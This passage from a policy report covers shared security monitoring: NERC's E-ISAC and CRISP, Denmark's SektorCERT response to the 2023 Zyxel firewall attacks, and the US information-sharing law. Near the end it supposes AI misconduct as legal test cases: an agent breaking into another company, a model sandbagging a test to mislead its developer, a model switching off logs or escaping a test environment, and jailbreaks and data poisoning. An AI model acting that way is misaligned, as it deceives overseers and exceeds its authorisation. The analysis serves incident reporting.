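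NERC has taken several steps to keep such reports away from its enforcement staff. Its code of conduct forbids E-ISAC employees to pass on information about possible violations, and forbids compliance staff to ask them for it. The two groups work separately, with a firewall between their computer networks. NERC also built a physical wall through its Washington office, according to the security consultant Tom Alrich. Utilities can report anonymously, or choose which groups within E-ISAC see what they send.

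Although the rules partly separate E-ISAC from NERC, Ball said that general trends E-ISAC observes can inform improvements to the compulsory standards. This seems sensible, since a regulator that ignored real attacks would write worse rules. But a utility's report could then contribute to a new obligation for the whole industry, even if it never leads to a fine for that utility.

In 2019 only 10% of E-ISAC's members shared anything through the portal, and a couple of members supplied much of what was shared. Cancel's explanation was that utilities under attack are too busy to write reports, and that some utilities still suspect their reports will reach NERC's auditors. Steve Swick, the security chief of American Electric Power and a member of E-ISAC's executive committee, thought NERC had made the separation between E-ISAC and the auditors clear, but said a few utilities still had concerns.

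Those concerns persisted in 2023. That June, Utility Dive reported on a study by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, which continues the work of a commission that Congress set up. The study found that utilities' lawyers sometimes advised them to withhold information from E-ISAC for fear of liability, possibly including enforcement. NERC replied that the separation had worked "without fail".

NERC may well be right, but the lawyers' advice could still be rational. If a report has a 1% chance of leading to a $2 million fine, its expected cost to the utility is $20,000, while most of the benefit goes to other companies. NERC would have to convince the lawyers that the chance was close to zero, and its own assurance is weak evidence for that.

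In a review of NERC's performance, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, named oversight of E-ISAC among the areas for improvement and ordered NERC to supply more information and revise its rules (FERC, 2020). In January 2021 FERC accepted NERC's explanation of how E-ISAC operates, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog. FERC still wanted to know more about what E-ISAC shares with NERC for writing standards, and NERC answered that May, as Balch's *NERC Submits Compliance Filing on 5-Year Order* (2021) records. NERC said that E-ISAC does not breach utilities' confidentiality when it helps with standards, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*. In these exchanges FERC was judging NERC's written account of its own rules. An outside auditor who checked access logs and interviewed staff in both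 E-ISAC and the rest of NERC would give lawyers worried about confidentiality better evidence.

Miller wanted to remove E-ISAC from NERC altogether. Ron Fabela of the security firm Xona Systems suggested CISA as a natural place for it, though he warned that federal agencies lag behind the private sector in this work. The Solarium study found no obvious solution, because a separate E-ISAC would probably lose important funding and relationships. Two years later, CISA withdrew funding from MS-ISAC, which makes a move to CISA look even less attractive.

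As a regulator, NERC can also require utilities to report their progress in fixing the problems identified in some of its security alerts. A voluntary centre can only ask for such reports, so it may hear mainly from companies with nothing to hide.

Because CRISP's devices work automatically, a utility's lawyers approve the arrangement once, when it joins, and don't get to object each time something embarrassing happens. The programme still depends on trust in NERC. E-ISAC's CRISP manager told Utility Dive that, for an earlier OT pilot, E-ISAC planned to analyse OT sensor results together with CRISP data on a platform at NERC's own data centre. The separation rules would apply there too, but a suspicious utility would probably prefer its data to stay in the laboratory.

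This problem would be harder for an AI centre inside a body that enforces rules on developers, because anonymity protects a frontier developer less than it protects a utility. The US Treasury will have a similar double role in Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds.

### What CRISP has detected

The best public example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that breaks into US infrastructure and stays there, apparently so it can cause disruption later. According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on the group to DOE and to participants in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA made it public. Volt Typhoon mostly uses tools already on its victims' machines and routes its traffic through hijacked home and office routers. This would probably have made it hard to detect with a sensor that only matches traffic against published signatures, as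 Albert mainly does.

That is impressive, but Ball described it while asking Congress for money. He did not say how many utilities the group had entered, or whether the early warning helped any of them remove it. The group had been active since mid-2021, more than a year before CRISP's first report.

CRISP has also helped show that an attack had not spread. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a widely used program from SolarWinds. About a quarter of the electricity companies that responded to NERC had installed the update. CRISP's data allowed E-ISAC to tell government agencies that there was little sign of the hackers' activity in the sector. A centre that relied on members' reports could not have said this with much confidence, because members that reported nothing might not have looked. E-ISAC's finding was still limited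 to what CRISP's devices could detect at participants' network boundaries.

Ball also noted that no cyber attack is known to have cut off power to customers in North America. Little of this can be credited to CRISP without evidence that it stopped an attack that would have caused an outage.

The inspector general's reports give some figures for CRISP but do not measure its success. DOE shared more than 500 unclassified indicators with companies through CRISP in 2019 and more than 600 in 2020. Over the same two years, the Department of Homeland Security sent DOE more than 9 million indicators and defensive measures through its general feeds. CRISP's smaller volume may be a strength. When Homeland Security began selecting its indicators more carefully, the number it sent to DOE fell from 428,391 in 2021 to 46,670 in 2022. Even then, there were too many, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's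 *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) reports that officials complained of "information-sharing fatigue".

All three reports concluded that DOE had met its legal duties on information sharing, and none made recommendations. The 2022 and 2023 reports state that the reviewers tested compliance with the law, not effectiveness. The published findings of the 2026 report also concern compliance. A utility deciding whether to pay for CRISP therefore cannot learn from these reports what share of intrusions the programme catches, how many false alarms it raises or how long its warnings take to arrive.

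Those figures would be hard to get from real network data, which contains few known attacks. For this reason, DOE recommended a laboratory test bed after the Essence pilot. Staged intrusions at a few willing utilities would be a more direct test, since the organisers would know what CRISP should have found. In 2026 the public power groups asked NERC to define what its major investments should achieve, such as better identification of risks, and to use the results when deciding whether to expand those investments.

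## Denmark's SektorCERT: what a sensor network across one sector detected, and what its public report got wrong

SektorCERT is a non-profit centre that monitors Danish critical infrastructure. In May 2023 intruders broke into 22 energy companies among its members through their firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a network and the internet. The centre's sensors detected the attacks, and its staff helped the companies shut the intruders out. Six months later it published a detailed account, much of which has held up. However, SektorCERT suggested that the later attacks might be a state operation, and they were more probably the work of ordinary criminals.

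### A centre that belongs to its industry

Energinet, the state-owned operator of the national power grid, founded the centre in April 2020 with two energy trade associations, according to State of Green's *The cyber resilience of Danish critical infrastructure* (2024). It began as EnergiCERT (CERT stands for computer emergency response team) and later became SektorCERT. Energinet now owns it with three associations, which represent green energy, district heating, and water and wastewater companies.

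The companies the centre serves pay for it, according to EnergiCERT's *Handbook on Threat Assessments* (2022). So no government can end the monitoring by cancelling a grant, which is how part of MS-ISAC's work ended. The state still has an indirect say through Energinet.

Joining is voluntary. TF-CSIRT's *SektorCERT (DK)*, an entry in a European directory of response teams, lists electricity, district heating, water, wastewater and transport companies as those the centre may serve. The Danish Energy Agency counted more than 170 sensors in an early tally. By October 2022 the network covered about 200 companies. SektorCERT had 300 members when it reported on the attacks, and 400 by 2024, when the security firm mnemonic became its partner for incident response. The centre's chair, Jørgen Christensen, mentioned more than 300 sensors and honeypots (decoy systems that attract and record attacks)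 in an undated talk, IDA's *Elnet-infrastruktur og SektorCERT*.

Even a membership of 400 leaves out many small operators. One Danish association represents about 1,600 small, consumer-owned waterworks, according to doi.dk's *Network of sensors to prevent cyberattacks on water utilities* (2025), so most of them cannot be among the 400. In late 2024 a pro-Russian group hacked a small waterworks, and 450 households briefly lost water.

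SektorCERT has no official powers. It told members in its handbook that it was not an authority and could only recommend measures. It coordinated its threat levels with PET, the domestic intelligence service, and with the state's Centre for Cybersecurity, which says it runs its own sensor network and receives reports of serious incidents. EU law requires every member state to designate national response teams. The Centre for Cybersecurity's *CERT* describes the centre's national roles and its work in EU and NATO networks. SektorCERT is separate from these arrangements, and its standing among response teams rests on a voluntary accreditation it has held since August 2021.

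Energinet's position partly resembles NERC's, because it has public duties and also part-owns the centre that sees its members' weaknesses. A 2025 order from the Danish Energy Agency sets security rules for energy companies and governs Energinet's official tasks in preparing the sector for emergencies. The conflict of interest looks milder than at NERC because Energinet is only one of four owners, but a cautious company would still ask what Energinet can see.

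EnergiCERT wrote that at its two highest threat levels it puts the interests of society above those of individual companies, which might also surprise members. A small utility could have to wait while analysts help a larger one. An AI company would want to know whether a centre could use the same rule to justify disclosing the company's data.

### Eleven break-ins on one day

On 25 April 2023 Zyxel, a Taiwanese manufacturer, announced a flaw in several of its firewalls, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and released a patch. An outsider could take full control of a firewall by sending it a single specially built data packet, without a username or password. Many SektorCERT members used these firewalls to protect industrial control systems, often with no other protection. Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure*, which quotes the centre's report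 at length, reports that SektorCERT sent members an extraordinary warning on 1 May. The centre had seen no attacks in Denmark yet, but partners abroad expected them.

Some members still did not install the patch. Their reasons included the cost and a belief that the supplier would do it, according to CircleID's *Denmark Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023). Others did not know they had the device. A warning is of little use to a member that doesn't know what equipment it runs, and a school or hospital may similarly not know which AI model a supplier has built into its software.

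On 11 May the attackers sent their packets to 16 energy companies at about the same time. The attack worked at 11 of them, and the firewalls returned their settings and current usernames. SektorCERT took this to be reconnaissance. The attack failed at the other five, possibly because the attackers had formatted the packets badly.

A company looking only at its own traffic would have had to notice one odd packet and then work out that other companies had received the same one. SektorCERT could see the pattern across its members. But the intruders attacked all their targets at once, which, as SektorCERT pointed out, left no time for the first victim to warn the others. The earlier pooling calculation does not measure how much warning members get. In this case they got none, and the shared view helped by speeding up the response.

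At the time of the attack, SektorCERT had no staff on duty outside working hours, but its team chose to work through the evening and night. According to the IT firm Conscia, they identified the companies the attackers had reached, contacted them and worked with their suppliers. Together they secured all 11 companies. The later contract with mnemonic gives every member access to a much larger response team, which should help if attackers again hit many companies at once.

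SektorCERT concluded that only this quick reaction saved the infrastructure. The reaction certainly removed the intruders' access, but they had so far only collected information, so it is unknown whether they would have used that access to cut anyone's power.

### The second wave

On 22 May a sensor raised an alarm because a member's firewall was downloading new software over an insecure connection. Intruders had added the firewall to a Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and were using it to flood targets in Hong Kong and the US with traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks*. They compromised more members over the next several days. SektorCERT counted 22 companies in total, so at least 11 fell victim after the first wave.

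Several of these companies went into "island mode". In the centre's handbook, the limited form of island mode means restricting or cutting network connections that essential services can do without. This precaution is disruptive, but a utility can still supply power while taking it. Help Net Security instead explained island mode as isolation from the national electricity network. The known effects were limited. The Record reported lost visibility at three remote sites.

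SektorCERT suspected a more capable attacker for two reasons. First, it thought the intruders had used two further Zyxel flaws two days before the company announced them on 24 May. Few criminals have access to undisclosed flaws of this kind.

The other clue was a single packet of 1,340 bytes, which an analyst found among the billions the sensors recorded that day. It went to an internet address that Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, had used about a year before. Sandworm cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. According to other sources that SektorCERT consulted, the group was still using the address a few months before the packet was sent.

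SektorCERT wrote that it could neither confirm nor deny Sandworm's involvement and had no evidence to accuse Russia. But it also reported indications that a state actor may have taken part, and wrote that the attackers "got it right every time".

### Forescout's reanalysis

In January 2024 the security company Forescout compared the public report with recordings from its own honeypots. Its paper *Clearing the Fog of War* (2024) concluded that the two waves were not directly connected and that the second was probably part of a mass campaign against unpatched firewalls anywhere.

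Its best evidence is that the same attack reached machines with no connection to Danish energy. From 24 to 26 May, Forescout's decoys recorded 12 attacks that exploited the April flaw. The attackers tried to install two files, one of them named "mipskiller", from servers that also appear in SektorCERT's report. David Swan Consulting's *Cyber-Intelligence Report* (2023) quotes a passage saying that SektorCERT had found a program of that name in all the cases in the days after 22 May. Some of the decoys did not even imitate Zyxel products, so the attackers evidently did not choose their targets very carefully.

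The dates fit too. A researcher published working attack code for the April flaw on 19 May, someone scanned the internet for vulnerable Zyxel firewalls on 20 May, and the second wave reached Denmark on 22 May. Similar attacks on the decoys continued until October.

Forescout also had an ordinary explanation for the packet. Romania's cyber security directorate had listed the suspicious address as part of a criminal botnet, and in July a network storage device was probably using it. The address may therefore have belonged to a hacked device that criminals and Sandworm both used. The undisclosed flaws were harder to exploit than the April one, and Forescout doubted that anyone able to exploit them would waste them on such a sloppy attack. Firewalls that immediately start flooding foreign websites also attract attention, which a spy preparing to sabotage a power company would want to avoid.

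SektorCERT had traffic from the victims themselves, which Forescout lacked. Forescout could not establish how the intruders had got into the Danish firewalls in the second wave, and it accepted that proof of the undisclosed flaws would point strongly to a more targeted attack. It also raised the possibility that the first intruders had passed their access to the botnet's operators. Still, the matching files and servers are hard to explain if the second wave was aimed at Denmark, so Forescout's reading is more convincing.

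It is still unclear who carried out the first wave. The attackers wrote their own exploit code at least a week before any was public, and they acted quietly once inside. Forescout did not rule out that they were targeting critical infrastructure, but it found no direct link to Sandworm and thought a moderately skilled attacker could have written the code in the two weeks after the patch.

SektorCERT argued that the attackers chose their targets carefully, mainly because they hit only vulnerable firewalls, although no public service showed which ones were vulnerable and the centre had seen no scans beforehand. Forescout replied that the attackers could have listed likely Zyxel firewalls and assumed that these were unpatched. One search engine for internet-connected devices showed more than 700 such firewalls in Denmark. SektorCERT had not said whether it was sure that no patched firewalls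 received the attackers' packets. Its argument fails if any did, which the centre's own sensor records might show.

A centre with sensors in only one sector is especially prone to mistaking indiscriminate attacks for targeted ones. SektorCERT's sensors record only attacks on Danish infrastructure companies, so a campaign against the whole internet can look like a campaign against Denmark. Sensors placed only at frontier AI developers would have the same bias, and analysts could easily mistake routine scanning for an operation against AI companies. A centre can guard against this by comparing its data with recordings from elsewhere before describing an attack as targeted.

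### What publication gave away and what it gained

SektorCERT released its report publicly, as TLP:CLEAR, on 13 November 2023. The report described the attacks in detail but did not name the victims. Because SektorCERT has 300 members, leaving out the names protects the victims from embarrassment, though the attackers knew which companies they had hit.

The report explained to members how their colleagues had failed and advised them, among other things, to make an inventory of every device on the network and separate control systems from exposed ones. It also gave outsiders evidence that companies usually keep to themselves. Michael Langer of the security company Radiflow called it a "relatively rare learning opportunity" in *Cybersecurity in the Shadows* (2023). Because the report printed internet addresses, file names and packet sizes, Forescout could check SektorCERT's interpretation and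 correct it, which was probably the greatest public benefit and one SektorCERT did not intend. Without these details, readers would have had no way to test the report's suspicion of Russia.

Attackers could also learn from the report. It disclosed that the analysts could find a single suspicious packet, which addresses they recognised, and that the centre had lacked staff at night. It also showed that simultaneous attacks defeat warnings and that some utilities did not know which firewalls they owned. The six-month delay made some of this less dangerous, because members had time to patch and attackers change addresses often anyway. The staffing gap may also be closed, since TF-CSIRT now lists the centre as open around the clock, but utilities' poor knowledge of their own equipment takes longer to fix.

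The delay put companies outside Denmark at a disadvantage, though. Botnets were still attacking Zyxel firewalls that summer and autumn, when the technical details would have been most useful. SektorCERT works with other European response teams and may have passed them the details privately. A centre can reduce this disadvantage by using a tear line, which means releasing addresses and file names within days and keeping its account of the victims, and any theory about the culprit, for later.

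The delay also makes the attribution harder to excuse. In July 2023, four months before SektorCERT published its report, WA SOC, a government security centre in Western Australia, warned in *Unpatched Zyxel Devices are Being Roped Into DDoS Botnets* (2023) that botnets were exploiting the April flaw. Two of the attacking addresses it listed also appear in Forescout's recordings from June.

Other publications soon dropped SektorCERT's caveats. Infosecurity Magazine named the group in its headline, *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Danish critical infrastructure companies* (2023), an entry in its tracker of state cyber operations, states as fact that Sandworm broke into all 22 companies. It also lists North Korea as the suspected sponsor, presumably a mix-up with another case. CircleID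 called SektorCERT the Danish cyber security authority, which made a private association's suspicion look like an official finding.

Such errors can leave other organisations less safe. Forescout warned that companies elsewhere may ignore an attack if they believe it was aimed at one country. The Record's *Further analysis of Denmark attacks leads to warning about unpatched network gear* repeated this warning for a wider audience. A German water company that read about Russian spies attacking the Danish grid would have had little reason to check its own Zyxel firewall, although nearly 80% of the potentially vulnerable devices that Forescout could identify were in Europe.

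## The US law that protects shared security data, and its repeated near-expiry

A US company that passes security data to a competitor, a shared SOC or the government may face a lawsuit from a customer, an antitrust claim, a public records request or a regulator's questions. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that choose to share, but only for information about threats to computer systems. Much of what an AI company might want to report is not covered. The Act has lapsed twice since September 2025, and it will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

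### What the Act permits and protects

Suppose a frontier developer lets a shared SOC put a sensor on its network, and the sensor records traffic to a server that hackers control.

The Act allows a private organisation to monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and another organisation's systems with written consent. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over monitoring that follows these rules. Without this protection, some defensive monitoring might violate wiretapping or surveillance rules, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA in November 2026. The permission would cover a nonprofit operator such as CIS but not a federal agency, so a centre run directly by the government would need another legal basis for reading a developer's traffic.

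The developer may then give the server's address to other companies or to the government, and nobody can sue it for doing so. For sharing with the federal government, however, this immunity generally applies only when the developer uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A developer that emailed the address to the FBI would keep most of the Act's other protections but could lose this one. The immunity also covers only the sharing, so if the hackers got in because the developer had left a server unpatched, customers whose data they stole can still sue over the theft.

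Competitors may exchange such information, and help each other investigate or stop an attack, without violating antitrust law. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. Two developers could therefore compare the methods of one suspicious account fairly safely. Swapping lists of every customer they have suspended would be riskier, especially if each then refuses to serve the people on the other's list. The Justice Department reported in the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) that some companies still worry about antitrust law after ten years of this exemption.

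Information shared under the Act is exempt from federal, state, tribal and local public records laws, and sharing it does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, according to law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). A Traffic Light Protocol label alone cannot provide these protections. The Act also gives originator control some legal force, because a company that receives an indicator must respect any lawful restrictions the supplier placed on it.

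Federal and state authorities may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, though they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. This resembles the arrangement between E-ISAC and NERC, but it is set by statute. The protection covers only lawful activities, and a company that broke a compulsory standard was arguably not acting lawfully. A regulator that learns the same facts from another source can also use them freely. These limits may be partly why, as the Justice Department also reported, some companies expect cooperation with law enforcement to cause them regulatory trouble.

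Before sharing anything, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the data or by using software designed to do this. For example, it can share the address an attacker used to send a malicious email, but it should remove the names of uninvolved colleagues who were copied on it.

### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

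These protections for sharing apply to two kinds of information. A "defensive measure" is a technique for detecting, preventing or mitigating a threat, such as a rule that blocks a hostile address. The other kind, a "cyber threat indicator", is the more important for incident data. The U.S. Code now keeps both definitions in section 650 of its title on domestic security. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

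- malicious reconnaissance, such as scanning a network for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, or unusual activity that suggests one exists
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data
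- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids its disclosure

The definition of "cybersecurity threat" limits the last item, which otherwise looks like a catch-all. The term means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. It excludes speech and other actions that the First Amendment protects, as well as actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

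The word "necessary" may also limit what counts as an indicator. If one command in a 200-page agent transcript shows how an attack worked, that command is clearly an indicator, but the rest of the transcript may not be.

### Three AI examples

No court appears to have applied these definitions to the behaviour of an AI system, so what follows is analysis rather than settled law.

The law applies most easily when an AI agent breaks into another company. It defines a threat by an action and its possible effects, and does not require a human attacker. The victim could almost certainly share the addresses the agent used, the flaw it exploited and a description of what it took. The agent's developer could share the same technical details. The developer would have a weaker legal case for sharing the rest of the transcript, such as the instructions its staff gave the agent or the passages that suggest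 why the agent attacked, which investigators may need most.

The Act would also protect the developer less than the victim. It would give the developer immunity for sharing a record of the break-in, but not for the break-in itself. The limit on regulators might not help either, since a developer whose agent has just entered someone else's network may struggle to argue that this was a lawful activity.

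A transcript of a model deceiving its testers is usually probably not an indicator. Suppose a model deliberately fails a chemistry test so that its developer will underestimate it. This could matter a great deal for safety, but nobody has tried to harm a computer system or its data. The developer's best argument would rest on the broad definition of a vulnerability, which includes any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control, but a general tendency to lie seems too remote from that. If the model had deceived its testers to switch off a log or escape a closed test environment, the log or environment would count as a security control, and the Act would plausibly cover the relevant part of the transcript.

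The third example is a customer who asks a model for help with a biological weapon. The danger is to people rather than to information systems, so the request is very probably not an indicator. Scanning conversations for such requests would not obviously be monitoring for a cybersecurity purpose either. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of purposes for which the government may use indicators it has properly received.

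If the customer used a trick to get past the model's safeguards, it is harder to say whether the law covers sharing that trick. A developer could argue that the trick is a method of defeating a security control, but the law defines security controls as protecting systems and their information, whereas a filter on biology questions protects the public. The developer would be safest sharing the trick without the customer's name or the conversation. To warn the authorities about the customer, it might instead rely on the Stored Communications Act, which allows certain providers to disclose messages to the government in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. That exception does not cover warning a rival developer whom the customer may approach next.

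Distillation and data poisoning are also hard to classify. Distillation through ordinary paid queries could be just a breach of terms of service. But the exclusion applies only to consumer terms, so a breach of a business contract might still qualify. The doubts *AI Integrity* raised about data poisoning seem partly justified. An intruder who alters a developer's training files is plainly attacking the integrity of information, but someone who publishes misleading web pages for a developer to collect may not be.

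Other laws can still protect information outside the definition. Federal public records law, for example, exempts confidential commercial information, and California has a separate exemption for the AI incident reports it receives. But a company would have to find a separate protection for each risk, and there may be none for exchanges between competitors.

### The privacy dispute of 2015

When the Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill in March 2015, Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, cast the only vote against it and called it "a surveillance bill by another name". Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, also opposed it, objecting that it overrode existing privacy laws and defined threats too broadly. Companies would have to remove only the personal information that they knew to be irrelevant, so a company that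 checked carelessly could share a lot of it. The data could then reach the National Security Agency, and police could use some of it to investigate crimes other than hacking. DHS also warned that summer that the bill could sweep away important privacy protections.

The sponsors, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, replied that sharing was voluntary, that companies had to remove irrelevant personal information, and that the bill concerned technical evidence of attacks rather than private messages. Companies would also need to send data through DHS, a civilian department, to get full immunity. The Senate rejected Wyden's amendment to strengthen the duty to remove personal information and passed the bill by a large majority.

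The government's later evidence mostly supports the sponsors. For 2023 and 2024, officials at all seven federal bodies under review told the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General that they had received no notices about a failure to remove irrelevant personal information. They also said sharing under the Act had not harmed anyone's privacy or civil liberties. Senior prosecutors could not recall using information shared under the Act as evidence.

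Most of this evidence consists of the agencies' own statements, and the Justice Department does not count how often prosecutors use the information. The review also concerned federal agencies, so it provides little information about what companies send each other. Still, if information shared under the Act had become a major source of evidence for prosecutors, some would probably remember using it.

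The record is less reassuring for AI data, because transcripts can reveal far more about people's private lives than a list of hostile internet addresses. If Congress widened the definition to cover AI misuse, Wyden's objection would be much stronger than it was in 2015, and requiring a company to remove only what it knows to be irrelevant would be too weak.

### How much companies have shared

The Act required DHS to build a channel for receiving threat information. CISA runs this channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), as a free service that sends indicators between computers in real time. Its volume has been very uneven, according to figures in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

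| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participating organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The 93% fall from 2020 to 2022 happened largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its system into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation found out about the service only through its own research. But the pause cannot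 explain most of the lost participants, because their number had already halved in 2021.

The 2024 recovery is also weaker than it looks, because one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March, supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. It added more than 4 million indicators to each. If the annual total is the sum of the collections, all other participants contributed at most about 2.3 million, and many of the platform's indicators may have been counted twice.

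Little of the increase reached some of the intended users. While the total number of indicators rose almost tenfold, the number the Department of Energy received through AIS rose by about half, and the number the Justice Department received fell by a third. The Commerce Department complained that many indicators lacked the context to tell whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security centre, which chose not to take indicators through AIS, said that information from CISA reached it weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

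It is hard to tell how much protection AIS provides. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those it interviewed found the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. CISA has stopped sharing classified indicators because it concluded that the results did not justify the technology and staff costs. This is some reason for caution about CRISP's classified comparisons, although CRISP does its matching differently.

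The Act also protects exchanges outside AIS, including those between companies in an ISAC, so the AIS figures do not measure the Act as a whole. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked US telecommunications networks. That is plausible, but the firm does not show that companies would have withheld the information without the Act.

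The figures show that legal protection and a free service are not enough to make organisations share, since sharing rose, collapsed and recovered while the Act's protections stayed the same. AIS also depended on one contributor at a time, and a centre for half a dozen frontier developers would be even more vulnerable to losing its largest contributor.

### Two lapses and a deadline on 11 December

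Congress set the Act to expire after almost ten years so that lawmakers would have to review it before renewing it. When it expired on 30 September 2025, Congress had agreed on neither a replacement nor a budget, and the government shut down the next day.

| Dates | Status of the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | Original term |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed | Government shutdown |
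| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Extension in the law that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed | The next funding law came too late |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Extension in a funding law, backdated to the first expiry |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Extension in a stopgap funding law signed on 2 September |

According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*, the February extension changed only the expiry date, so the Act's definitions still date from 2015. Information that a company shared before a lapse keeps its protection, but information shared during a lapse is at risk unless Congress backdates the next extension. Congress did this in February, but a careful lawyer would not advise a client to rely on it doing so again.

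The first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies still had their contracts, and other laws permit some monitoring and disclosure. Six weeks is also a short time in which to dismantle an established arrangement. The uncertainty would probably harm a new centre more, because a developer's lawyers would be deciding whether to sign a multi-year contract under a law with only weeks or months left. The contract could let the member suspend its sensors and reports whenever the Act lapses, but the centre would then lose its view of members' networks each time Congress missed a deadline.

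As of 5 December 2026, the Act is due to expire in six days, and no further extension has become law. The longest renewal proposed is in section 1706 of the House version of the annual defence bill, which would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The section would also add a definition of AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. Those changes would not obviously expand the definition of an indicator to include a deceptive model or a request for a biological weapon.

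The Senate's version of the defence bill contains no such renewal, and Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has resisted a long one. He will support one only with new restrictions on the agency CISA, whose past work on disinformation he regards as a threat to free speech. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that senior Trump administration officials want an extension without changes, and that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November for a ten-year extension. Paul objects to the agency rather than to the Act's protections, so improving the Act's privacy rules would probably not win him over.

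Some lawmakers fear that the defence bill could fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over the war with Iran and military spending, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Negotiators have considered attaching the bill to the next stopgap funding law.

A short extension looks more likely than either a ten-year renewal or a long lapse. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has sent Congress its requests for a stopgap lasting until 31 March. These would keep the existing exceptions, which presumably include the extension of the Act. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported on 3 December that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a government shutdown by 12 December at 17.5%. Paul should lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control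 of both chambers on 3 January, which would remove one obstacle to a longer renewal.

Other government programmes now depend on whether the law is renewed. In July, industry associations told House leaders that the administration believed a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, fundamentally at risk (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

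### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act protects specific pieces of information better than it protects conversations. Executives discussing an attack may want to cover which supplier failed, how long they could operate without it and what they would do next time. The antitrust exemption would cover some of this as help with preventing or mitigating a threat, but much of it would not count as an indicator.

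For nearly two decades, companies and officials held such conversations in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS ran until it abolished the council in early 2025. In mid-2026, DHS set up a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that CIPAC gave participants liability protections, which let them discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and that the DHS document establishing ANCHOR-CI omits these protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had relied on them to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

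The government said it wanted the new body to formalise and broaden the involvement of infrastructure operators and to respond faster to new threats, using lessons from CIPAC (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, called it a "game changer", and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it would ensure partners' voices were heard. Neither explained why the protections were missing. DHS may have doubted that it could promise them, since only Congress can grant an exemption from antitrust law, but it has not given that as its reason.

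ANCHOR-CI has a natural place for AI companies, because one of its four types of council is for industries that span several sectors or fit none of the traditional ones. Frontier developers in such a council could still exchange indicators under the 2015 Act while it remains in force. For wider discussions, their lawyers would probably insist on a written agenda and a lawyer present, which would make the developers less likely to describe a near miss frankly.

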